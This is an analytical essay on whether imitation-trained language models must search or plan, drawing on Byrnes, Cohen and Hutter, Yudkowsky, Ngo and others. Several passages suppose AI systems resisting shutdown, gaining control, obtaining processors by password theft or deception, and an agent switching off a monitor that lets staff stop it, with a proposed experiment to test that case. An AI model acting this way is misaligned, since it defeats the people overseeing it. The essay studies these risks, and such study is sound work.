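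The model trained only on games by players rated up to 1000 and the model trained only on games by players rated up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. This happened only at a very low temperature, which makes a model nearly always pick its most likely move.

Majority voting explains how this can happen. Suppose that in some position each expert finds the best move 40% of the time, and the other 60% is spread evenly over six bad moves, at 10% each. A model that learns from these experts will give the same probabilities. If it samples from them directly, it plays the best move 40% of the time and is no better than its teachers. A temperature T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to one:

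| Temperature | Chance of playing the best move |
|---|---|
| 1 | 40% |
| 0.5 | 73% |
| 0.25 | 98% |
| Close to 0 | about 100% |

At T = 0.5, for example, the best move has a weight of 0.4² = 0.16 and the six bad moves have a combined weight of 6 × 0.1² = 0.06, so the model plays the best move 0.16/0.22 ≈ 73% of the time. Although every expert plays a bad move more often than the best one, the best move is always the most common single choice.

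This depends on the experts making different mistakes. If half of them make the same mistake and 40% find the best move, the mistake is the most common move, and lowering the temperature to zero takes the model from being right 40% of the time to always being wrong. The researchers suspect that something like this explains why their third model, which learned from players rated up to 1500, did not surpass them. In the positions they could compare, the moves in its training games varied less. They suggest that a player rated 1000 may resemble a 1500 player who makes random mistakes, but that a 1500 player doesn't resemble a 2000 player in the same way.

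In the model trained on the weakest players, most of the gain came from a small number of positions. Lowering the temperature raised its chance of winning by an average of only 2.15 percentage points per move, but by more than 5 points in some positions where an ordinary player might blunder. Voting can select a good move only if enough players already make it, and Zhang and colleagues write that they have no evidence of the model finding solutions that a human expert couldn't have devised.

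The experiment therefore refutes a crude version of the reply about copying, in which a model can be only as good as its best teacher, but it doesn't refute Byrnes's version. It also partly supports the critics, because the model improved on its teachers without any sign of comparing lines of play. But the model was still likely to lose more often than it won against Stockfish, which does search, even at the weakest setting tested.

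### Pooling what different people know

In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) later described three ways a model can outperform everyone it learned from. They call the effect in the chess experiment skill denoising. To study all three, they invented a world of fictional people and places, so that their model, GPT-2, could not already know the facts, and had simulated experts write about it. When 100 experts each knew only 20% of the facts and made independent errors about the rest, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly.

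Skill selection works without voting. It requires that people write mostly about what they know. Suppose a lawyer and a cryptographer each answer 90% of questions correctly in their own field and 20% in the other's. On a test with equal numbers of questions from both fields, each scores 55%. If 80% of the text about each field comes from the person who knows it, a model that simply reproduces the mixture will be right

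0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 76%

of the time. If both wrote equally often about both fields, it would score 55%, like them.

In skill generalisation, the model goes further and answers questions that none of its sources could. One expert might know which firm a person works for, and another might know which city the firm is in. Neither can say which city the person works in, but a model that has learned both facts in a compatible form can combine them. Abreu and colleagues say their scheme leaves out "skill discovery", where a model would learn to do something that was in none of its sources.

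The unit distance proof resembles skill generalisation on a much larger scale, because it applied known number theory to a question about points in a plane. Imitation could well explain the model's wide knowledge of both subjects, but it less easily explains how the model found the right combination, because the model tried a great many ideas in its written reasoning before one worked.

### Whether copying a planner means planning

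"Copied" can refer to a planner's answers or to the planner's method. The route mapper in the delivery example copied answers, so it was useless when the bridge closed. Suppose the firm's dispatchers had always compared all eight routes, as the searcher does, and written out their working. A language model trained on those notes could learn to do the same. Given the new travel times, it would write out the sums and send the van through the tunnel.

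That model learned everything by imitation, and it searches for plans. Byrnes presents consequentialism and imitative learning as alternatives, but imitation is how a system acquires an ability, and plan search is what it does when it uses the ability, so both can be true of the same output. Human text contains a lot of written planning, including failed attempts and the reasons for giving them up, which a model can learn from during pretraining.

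Zack Davis dramatised this point in 2023, in a dialogue between a pessimist called Doomimir and a more hopeful character called Simplicia. Simplicia shows that GPT-4, playing an obedient assistant, agrees to be shut down so that someone can change its goals. Doomimir dismisses this as roleplay. Simplicia answers that "a simulation of an agent is an agent". When a language model does useful work, she says, it uses the reasoning steps a person would use. When it stops resembling people, for example by repeating one phrase over and over, it becomes useless rather than competently pursuing some alien goal.

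Doomimir compares the model to an alien actress whose captors have taught her to play an obedient character. Nobody can tell from her lines whether she plans to rebel after the show. Simplicia replies that the alien had goals of her own before she learned any lines, and learned them to avoid punishment. A network starts training with no such goals, so the comparison assumes what Doomimir needs to prove. But Simplicia's own slogan is less reassuring than she suggests, because it makes a simulated schemer as real as a simulated helper, and human text contains plenty of schemers. She admits she would like better assurance that the model will stay in character.

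A commenter objected that nobody in the example had tried to shut anything down. The user had only typed a sentence about it, and the model had replied. A better test would give a model in a scaffold a goal, pause it, insert an observation that the user is about to switch it off, and see what it plans to do. The commenter expected the model to pass but didn't think the result would matter much, because such agents would be unable to compete even with people. The forecast about competing with people looks wrong now that agents in scaffolds complete tasks that take a person a week. These agents have also had far more reinforcement learning than GPT-4, so a pass today would be weaker evidence about imitation.

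### The argument about a rational subroutine

If a model can copy the process of planning, the danger might return. In January 2023, Yudkowsky wrote that if you can simulate a person reasoning towards a goal, "somewhere inside you is the ability to do math and means-end reasoning". Means-end reasoning is another name for plan search. One could complete the argument by saying that this internal planner will notice that controlling humanity would help it reach its goal, and will therefore try to take control.

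Michael Cohen of the University of California, Berkeley, and Marcus Hutter of Google DeepMind dispute this in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*. They observe that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that few would accept human extinction if they did. An imitator that took over the world and let everyone die would therefore be a terrible imitation of a person, and training pushes the imitator to imitate people well.

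They make two further points against the internal planner. First, people plan somewhat lazily and don't use every resource in reach to make success more certain. A model that predicts people needs to simulate that kind of planning, and a perfect planner would make its predictions worse. Second, a planner needs inputs that specify its goal, the available actions and how those actions affect the world. Suppose the imitator simulates a person who is planning to manufacture computers by sending emails and making payments. The planning subroutine returns a list of keystrokes, but no computers get made unless something types them into a real email account. The subroutine could do harm directly only if its available actions were things the computer running it can do, and predicting a person gives no reason to set the problem up that way.

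The point about inputs is weaker for agents than for chatbots, because an agent's scaffold carries out what the model writes. If the agent has an email account, the keystrokes do get typed. Cohen and Hutter then have to rely on the plans being human ones, which still gives some protection, though people make harmful plans too.

Cohen and Hutter also answer an older version of the worry, which Yudkowsky raised in 2008. A very good predictor has to decide what to think about, and it makes those decisions with the goal of predicting accurately. Most goals are easier to reach with more resources, so the part of the system that directs its attention might try to obtain them. They reply that this part's choices have only ever affected the calculation it belongs to, so the simplest account it could form of its own effects ends when the calculation ends. An account that included the computer, the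 building and the rest of the Earth would be much more complicated and wouldn't predict anything better. This is a good reason to doubt that pretraining produces such a planner, but it depends on assumptions about which explanations a network tends to learn, and nobody has confirmed those by looking inside one.

Cohen and Hutter's conclusion covers only imitators. They say the risk from imitation is in "stark contrast" to the risk from systems trained to be as competent as possible over the long term, which they want regulators to restrict. The strongest language models now combine both kinds of training, so their conclusion doesn't establish whether these models are safe. Byrnes agrees with them about what makes imitation safer, but adds that imitation can't produce systems capable enough to matter in the end.

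### Learning that imitation may not teach

In March 2026, Byrnes gave his main reason for that limit, arguing that a model can learn what people know by imitating them, but not how to keep learning. By learning he means permanent changes that build on each other, like those in AlphaZero over a million games against itself, or in a person over 20 years in a new career.

Byrnes's thought experiment has two networks. One learns to play an Atari game from scratch by reinforcement learning, with its weights changing after each batch of experience. The other is a transformer trained on a million steps of this process to predict the first network's moves. Developers then freeze the transformer's weights and let it keep playing. Byrnes thinks it could imitate the first network at any stage covered by its training, but would not keep improving beyond the best play in its training data. To do that,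 it would have to reproduce the effect of millions of changes to another network's weights without changing its own. He says an ideal predictor with unlimited computing power could do this, but a transformer can't.

Byrnes gives the example of Joe, who studies category theory, a branch of mathematics, for a month. A language model can imitate Joe before or after that month, because it was trained on text from people at both stages. Byrnes doubts that it can imitate the learning in between well enough to learn a subject that nobody has written about.

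Byrnes doubts that a model could learn to build on a new subject placed in its context, the text it can read while working. He proposes training a model on text with all linear algebra removed and then giving it linear algebra textbooks to read. He predicts that it would be unable to build on them. Understanding eigenvectors requires understanding matrices, which requires understanding other things, and each forward pass has only a fixed number of layers in which to work this out. A human student's brain changes during weeks of study, so a page that made no sense at first eventually becomes clear. In his view, the model reads the page "with fresh eyes" for every token, and any notes it has written to itself are more text that it has to read in the same way.

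Commenters disputed this last step. One replied that a model could write an explanation that its early layers can process easily, so that later passes would start from a better position. Reinforcement learning could teach it which explanations help and when to try another. The same commenter thought that automating AI research might need little learning of this depth, because the subject already has well-developed concepts. Others said that the limit comes from transformers rather than from imitation. One of them had trained a recurrent network, which carries a changing internal state forward, to imitate a standard method for choosing between slot machines with unknown payouts. The training runs were 50 choices long, but the network kept learning successfully up to the hundredth choice. This is a small, informal result on a problem far easier than developing a new field of mathematics, but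 it shows that imitation can teach at least a simple learning rule.

Byrnes was unimpressed by published papers that claim something similar for reinforcement learning, because he thought they confuse learning a skill from a teacher with learning how to learn. He suggested a simple test in which researchers stop recording the teacher well before it has finished improving, train the imitator on that incomplete record, and see whether it goes on to beat every score in the record. One commenter at first thought a paper had shown this, but agreed after some discussion that its graph did not.

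### The sealed box

In the comments on his February essay, Byrnes proposed a hypothetical test of the argument. Millions of language models would spend the equivalent of thousands of years in a sealed box containing a virtual world. Humans in that position would invent new sciences and technologies, but Byrnes thinks language models as we know them could not.

He considers two ways they might try. The models could keep everything they discover in very long contexts, which he expects to fail for the same reason as the linear algebra textbooks. Or the box could contain a way to update their weights. Some process would then have to select which new ideas to keep, because errors will build up over the centuries if the models keep whatever seems right to them. Byrnes argues that this selection has to depend on consequences to work indefinitely. As it continues, what the models learned from human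 text has less and less influence, and their human-like restraint weakens as a result.

A commenter in the thread objected that Byrnes was describing models that are bad at imitating people. People in a box would invent things, the commenter argued, so a perfect imitator of people would too. Even competent adults who could remember only the last hour, but already knew how to write, might invent a great deal by taking obsessive notes. Their inventing would depend on consequences, as all human inventing does, but social instincts would keep it from being ruthless. The commenter asked why a model that can acquire something like those instincts from text couldn't use them while it learns new things. Byrnes clarified that he considers the models' knowledge deep, and that his claim is only about how they could go on acquiring more.

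The objector has found the weak point in the either-or conclusion. Byrnes may be right that centuries of unaided discovery require selection by consequences, but people show that this kind of selection can exist without ruthlessness. He accepts this about people, and he researches how their brains manage it. The remaining dispute is whether a model could keep the restraint it learned from human text through a long process of learning that rewards results. The objector was not very hopeful either, and thought developers who tried this would probably make the models ruthless by accident.

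Passing the test would also take much more than fulfilling Ngo's hope that AI systems could help make later ones safe. That might take years of research with people checking the results, not millennia without them, so a language model could fail the test and still help in this way. But Byrnes set his standard before the autumn proofs and gave a reason for it, so he isn't changing it to avoid them.

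Early in 2026 he told Liron Shapira, host of the podcast *Doom Debates*, that language models get their power mainly from imitation and struggle more the further they get from anything people have written. He admitted that he would have underestimated them if forced to guess earlier. Since then, AI systems have solved hundreds of open problems. They have also helped prove the best-known conjecture in mathematics, as *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) recounts.

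Those results are hard to reconcile with a strong reading of what he told Shapira, but they barely test his claim about the box. A model's weights normally stay fixed while it works on a problem, so anything new it discovers has to stay in its context. If the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture really depends on a new kind of code, then a model invented a concept and used it without any change to its weights, which is more than we would expect from Byrnes's account. But a single code is much less than a field like linear algebra, where each idea depends on several others. Removing such a field from a model's training text and then giving the model a textbook on it would test the claim more directly. Nobody had run this experiment when Byrnes proposed it.

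## Whether the search can lie outside the model

According to the reply about copying, the search happened outside the model, in the people who wrote its training text. Some pessimists go further and argue that it hardly matters whether a model searches, because the danger is the same wherever the search takes place. They have placed the search in the training that shaped a system, in the plan the system produces and in the software around it. Each suggestion has some truth, but anyone who accepts all of them can no longer say what would count against the necessity claim.

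### A cat catching a mouse

When Ngo and Yudkowsky met again on 8 September 2021, Ngo pointed out that the visual cortex does impressive work by recognising patterns, without searching for high-scoring results. Yudkowsky agreed, but replied that no animal is only a visual cortex, and that a whole cat finds movements that lead to catching the mouse even as the surroundings change.

Yudkowsky did not think the cat had to compare movements as it pounced. In his account, failing to catch a mouse causes small adjustments all over the cat's brain, and on the next hunt the adjusted parts look up a response to what the cat sees. The lookups all work towards catching the mouse because earlier successes and failures shaped them. Someone who examined the brain for a part running a search might therefore find nothing. As a rough test of what belongs to this process, Yudkowsky added that if missing a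 mouse doesn't change the visual cortex, the visual cortex isn't part of it.

His test separates the two main kinds of language model training. In pretraining, the weights don't change in response to anything a text causes in the world. Reinforcement learning is much closer to the cat, because the weights do change when a program fails its tests. The cat is therefore a better analogy for today's agents than for GPT-3, which was Ngo's example.

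A search that ended with training also can't do everything that a search done while the model is in use can. Yudkowsky said that people do more explicit searching than cats, and that this is part of "why humans have spaceships and cats do not". A model that only looks up responses will resist being switched off if something similar earned rewards in training, whereas a model that searches could work out how to resist the first time anyone tried to switch it off.

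Lookups become less practical as the number of possible situations grows. In the first session, Yudkowsky argued that an effective book of rules of the form "if you observe this, do that" would be unmanageably long because reality is complicated. Every combination of closed roads would need its own rule, while the route searcher needs only an up-to-date map. A neural network can generalise, so it doesn't need a separate rule for each combination. Still, the impracticality of lookups is a good reason to expect training on varied problems to produce search in the present, as the default version of the claim predicts. That prediction is about the inside of a model, so a defender who relies on it can't also dismiss evidence from inside models.

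### A time machine with no mind

Ngo then asked why a planning system couldn't choose its plans as the visual cortex recognises objects, without being consequentialist about them. Yudkowsky replied, "You're asking for nonwet water!" He said the consequentialism is in "the work you're trying to do", whatever system does it, because a plan is a path through time to an outcome.

His illustration came from an unpublished story he wrote in 2002 and 2003, in which time travel is possible but history has to be consistent, so events must lead the traveller to go back and cause those same events. The people who built the time machine die because they would have stopped the trip if they had lived. Nobody in the story plans their deaths. Yudkowsky later asked people to imagine a malfunctioning time machine whose outputs are those that lead to more paperclips. The machine has no mind or desires, but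 its outputs will kill its programmers if their deaths would lead to more paperclips.

The example shows that selection by outcome can be dangerous even when no mind does the selecting, but not that every system able to solve a hard problem selects this way. Yudkowsky stipulates that the machine finds the outputs with the best result, however strange, whereas a real problem-solver may only ever consider a small, familiar set of possibilities.

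In *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, a writer called Raemon paraphrases alignment researcher John Wentworth's version of the argument. Wentworth imagines a list of all possible plans for curing cancer, ranked by how likely they are to work. The list contains no agent, but most of the plans that would work involve acquiring resources, and most ways of doing that are bad for people, because human values are complicated and a plan is unlikely to respect them by accident. An AI that only answers questions would still have to find one of the rare good plans, and a person checking its suggestions might have to read a great many bad ones first.

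How much this matters depends on which plans the system tends to produce. Suppose a million plans would work and 99% of them are harmful. A system that learned from people might be 1,000 times as likely to produce any given harmless plan as any given harmful one. The second row of the table shows a harder problem, where nearly all the harmless plans fail. All the numbers are invented.

| Harmless plans that work | Harmful plans that work | Chance of harm, picking at random | Chance of harm, favouring harmless plans |
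|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 990,000 | 99% | 9% |
| 10 | 990,000 | nearly 100% | 99% |

In the first row, two systems solve the same problem but one is 11 times as likely to do harm, so the work alone doesn't determine the danger. In the second row, the human-like habits hardly help. Wentworth's argument therefore gets stronger as problems get harder, but we can't tell from it how hard a problem has to be before no harmless plans are left.

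Ngo made a similar objection in the comments. He replaced "cure cancer" in Wentworth's argument with other tasks, from beating a chess grandmaster to taking over the galaxy. The argument has the same structure each time, yet it clearly fails for chess. Ngo guessed that it also fails for the Riemann hypothesis, but was willing to concede that it holds for taking over the galaxy. He wanted to know why curing cancer should count as one of the dangerous tasks.

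One commenter answered that a task is safe if it is easy or isolated from the real world. Proving the Riemann hypothesis is hard but isolated, whereas starting a billion-dollar company is neither easy nor isolated. Ngo asked in reply why danger shouldn't begin with tasks half as tricky, or ten times as tricky. Another commenter showed that even chess becomes dangerous if the plans aren't limited to legal moves. If asked for the plan most likely to win, an AI might tell its user to hint at the grandmaster's affair by asking how his trip to Madrid went.

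### Plans for situations that nobody is in

Ngo also distinguished two kinds of system in the 2021 dialogue. One receives a goal and a description of a real or imaginary situation, and writes a plan for reaching the goal from that situation. The other tries to achieve goals in the situation it is actually in. Ngo agreed that the first system's plans are consequentialist, but thought that writing such plans differs importantly from pursuing a goal.

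Yudkowsky accepted that the first system could exist and would be somewhat less dangerous. He doubted that training would reliably produce it, because a system trained on hypothetical situations might not end up caring only about hypothetical ones. His main answer was that someone could describe the real world to the planner and call it a hypothetical. The planner would then be the dangerous consequentialist that Ngo had distinguished it from, even though nothing inside it had changed.

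Soares, who was moderating, noted that some readers would still distinguish the planner, which only describes plans, from the agent, which carries them out. Yudkowsky agreed that they differ, but said the planner was "one line of outer shell command away" from being dangerous. Ngo suggested training a system to give only short, high-level plans, which would leave less room to manipulate the people carrying them out. Yudkowsky answered with a one-line program that prints an instruction telling Ngo to save the world, which is completely safe but useless. He thinks the danger comes from how much work it takes to find a plan that succeeds.

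He was right that a small change in software can turn a planner into an agent, and developers now make that change routinely. But Ngo's planner is not a counterexample to the necessity claim, because a system that finds plans for any situation and goal is very probably searching already. The two men were arguing about whether such a search is dangerous. A planner given a description of the real world still works on whatever goal it receives, so the next request could be for a plan to shut it down. This makes the planner safer, and it changes only if the system starts protecting its current goal from being replaced.

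### A loop around the model

*Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth*, a 2022 essay, tells a story about a text predictor with no wants, no memory and no training in pursuing goals. Its user asks for the best way to get a lot of paperclips by tomorrow, and it suggests buying them online. When the user asks for a better way, it writes a short script that would prompt the model for a list of ideas, prompt it again for code to carry out each one, and run all the code. The user reads the script and decides not to run it.

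In the essay's alternative scenario, some copies of the model notice that they are badly coordinated and write programs to fix this. Those programs call more copies, and one branch starts to store results in a database and shuts down the rest. The resulting system pursues paperclips relentlessly. The essay describes it as evolving "around the model", which is unchanged and still only answers questions.

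The story illustrates how a search could arise outside a model, but it isn't evidence that one would. Each step has to go right, and according to the essay itself, the code might crash. A critic of *Optimality is the tiger and agents are its teeth* complained that people hold such pictures of consequentialism very confidently without "actually digging beneath those metaphors".

Commenters on Soares's 2023 essay about wanting had a more practical version of this dispute. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, said that people wrote the prompts and scaffolds for the agents of the time, understood why these worked, and could read the intermediate goals in the model's written reasoning. The model itself, which nobody understood well, only had to deal with the next step. Greenblatt compared it to a short-sighted employee whose manager keeps redirecting them towards a long-term objective. According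 to another comment in the thread, corporations often work like this too. If so, a system can reach a distant goal even though the parts that do the work don't want it.

Daniel Kokotajlo, another safety researcher, replied that such a system would still want things. Soares had claimed that success at long tasks comes with wanting, but not that the wanting must be hidden or uncontrollable. Kokotajlo preferred to establish the first claim before arguing about whether people could see and control what future systems want. He agreed that if they could, the outlook would be fairly good.

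Christiano objected that this makes the claim true but no longer important. If a model suggests good ways around obstacles and someone connects it to machinery that carries them out, we can say that the whole system wants the result, but this isn't the uncontrollable kind of wanting that arguments about AI risk depend on. He called it a "sleight of hand" to define any system that completes a long task as having wanted to complete it, and then claim that an AI that wants something will undermine its safety tests.

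Christiano's criticism is correct. Kokotajlo was also right to look at the whole system, since that is what spends money and deletes files. The boundary between model and scaffold matters more when people want to change what the system does. In the delivery example, a programmer could make the scaffold minimise fuel instead of minutes by editing one line. If training had built a preference for speed into the model's weights, that edit might not be enough.

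Greenblatt said that his argument would no longer hold if most of an agent's power came from reinforcement learning. Another commenter thought this quite likely because the gains would be too tempting. Developers have since trained agents with a great deal of reinforcement learning, and models probably now do some of the work that scaffolds used to do. Describing an agent as a harmless model inside a well-understood scaffold is much more accurate for the agents of 2023 than for those of 2026.

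### A claim that no system could refute

If the search can be in any of these places, even a card on a van's dashboard that reads "bridge, high street, front gate" passes every test, though it can't give another route when the bridge closes. Someone compared the routes before writing the card, so there was a search in its history. The route is a path through time to a destination, so the plan is consequentialist. If a clerk at the depot picks a card from a shelf for each delivery, there is also a search around the card.

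A language model meets this standard just as easily, because gradient descent searched for its weights, any successful answer leads to an outcome, and most models run inside some software. So if "solving hard problems requires search" means only that there is a search somewhere, no language model could be a counterexample, and nothing researchers find inside a model could count for or against the claim.

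*Some problems with ordinal optimization frame* gives an even more extreme example from physics, a container with one type of gas molecule in each half. As the gases mix, the container moves to states that rank higher on a scale of how mixed they are, though no part of it is responsible for the improvement. A commenter on Soares's essay made the general point that any sequence of behaviour maximises the expected value of something. Because that description fits every system, it can't help us pick out the dangerous ones.

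This problem came up in *Context-dependent consequentialism*, a dialogue between the researchers Jeremy Gillen and Matt MacDermott. MacDermott asked whether language models would need more consequentialist algorithms to become good at pursuing goals, or could run the same sort of algorithms more competently. Gillen thought it "tautologically true" that they would need consequentialist algorithms, because he used the term for whatever algorithms produce consequentialist behaviour. MacDermott thought Gillen was inferring an algorithm from a system's success at some tasks, then using the algorithm to predict its behaviour on others. If the behaviour defines the algorithm, inferring the algorithm adds no information.

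Gillen had a better argument that didn't depend on the definition. It concerned an AI that can complete a novel six-month research project in machine learning. Gillen claimed that at least ten parts of the project would be further from the AI's training data than a plan to get more processors by finding passwords or tricking someone into granting access. An AI that could do the project could therefore probably carry out that plan too. MacDermott had no refutation, but he was more interested in whether the AI would tend to do so. He thought a model could know how to take over a server without ever considering this as a way to finish its research. Researchers can test both claims, because each predicts what a particular system will do in a new situation.

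Yudkowsky's position can also be put in testable terms. He had told Ngo that "very very little is universally necessary over the design space", so he wasn't trying to prove that every solver contains a search. The time machine supports the claim that if something selects outputs strongly enough by their results, it will select dangerous ones when those work best. In a later session, he and Ngo discussed an example of what such selection predicts. If someone wants money and a new regulation blocks their way of making it, they will look for another way that gets around the regulation. The card on the dashboard would fail such a test, and a cat's reflexes might too.

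### Three systems and a spending monitor

We can ask three questions about a particular system without assuming that there is always a search somewhere. Does anything select the system's plans by their results in the real world? Do the candidate plans include ways of resisting correction? Can people see and change what the system is aiming for?

For example, suppose a company wants to cut its computing bill. One of its programs is a monitor that costs money to run and allows staff to stop an AI agent. The company could use a language model in several ways:

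| | One question | The same model in a loop | A model trained on outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection by real-world results | Only if the model compares results while answering | Yes, if the loop keeps the changes that lower the bill | Yes in training, and possibly again in use |
| Ways of resisting correction | It may suggest one, but a person has to act on it | Available if the agent can reach the monitor | Available, and perhaps already rewarded |
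| Target that people can see and change | Yes, in the question | Mostly, in the prompt and the code | Only partly, because some of it may be in the weights |

If a manager asks the model once how to save money, the answer may well be to switch off the monitor, since advice on cutting costs often includes removing programs that seem useless. The manager can ignore the answer. This set-up doesn't reward the model for persuading her, though a model that learned to persuade people during earlier training might still try to.

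In the loop, a scaffold prompts the same model for a change every hour, carries it out, and keeps it if the bill falls. Switching off the monitor lowers the bill, so the loop keeps that change, which also makes the agent harder to stop. This happens because the scaffold selects changes by their actual effect on the bill, without the model acquiring any new goal. Staff can fix this by adding a rule to the code or by removing the agent's access to the monitor.

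The third model has practised on thousands of simulated companies and earned a reward whenever it lowered a bill. If the simulations included monitors, it may have learned to switch them off by reflex. It could then do so in a new job with a different prompt, without comparing any plans at the time. Staff can read the reward rule but can't easily tell from the weights what the model has learned from it. If the simulations had no monitors, the model would have no such reflex and would have to work out that the monitor was in the way.

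These cases overlap in practice, because most current agents run outcome-trained models in loops. Researchers could still separate the contributions by taking one model that had been through the cost-cutting training and one that hadn't, and running each in two scaffolds, one that carries out a single suggestion and one that loops. They would tell all four agents to leave the monitor alone and count how often each switched it off. If the trained model did so in both scaffolds and the other model in neither, the problem would be in the weights. If both models did so only in the loop, rewriting the loop should fix it. If only the trained model did so, and only in the loop, testing it on single questions would have missed the danger.
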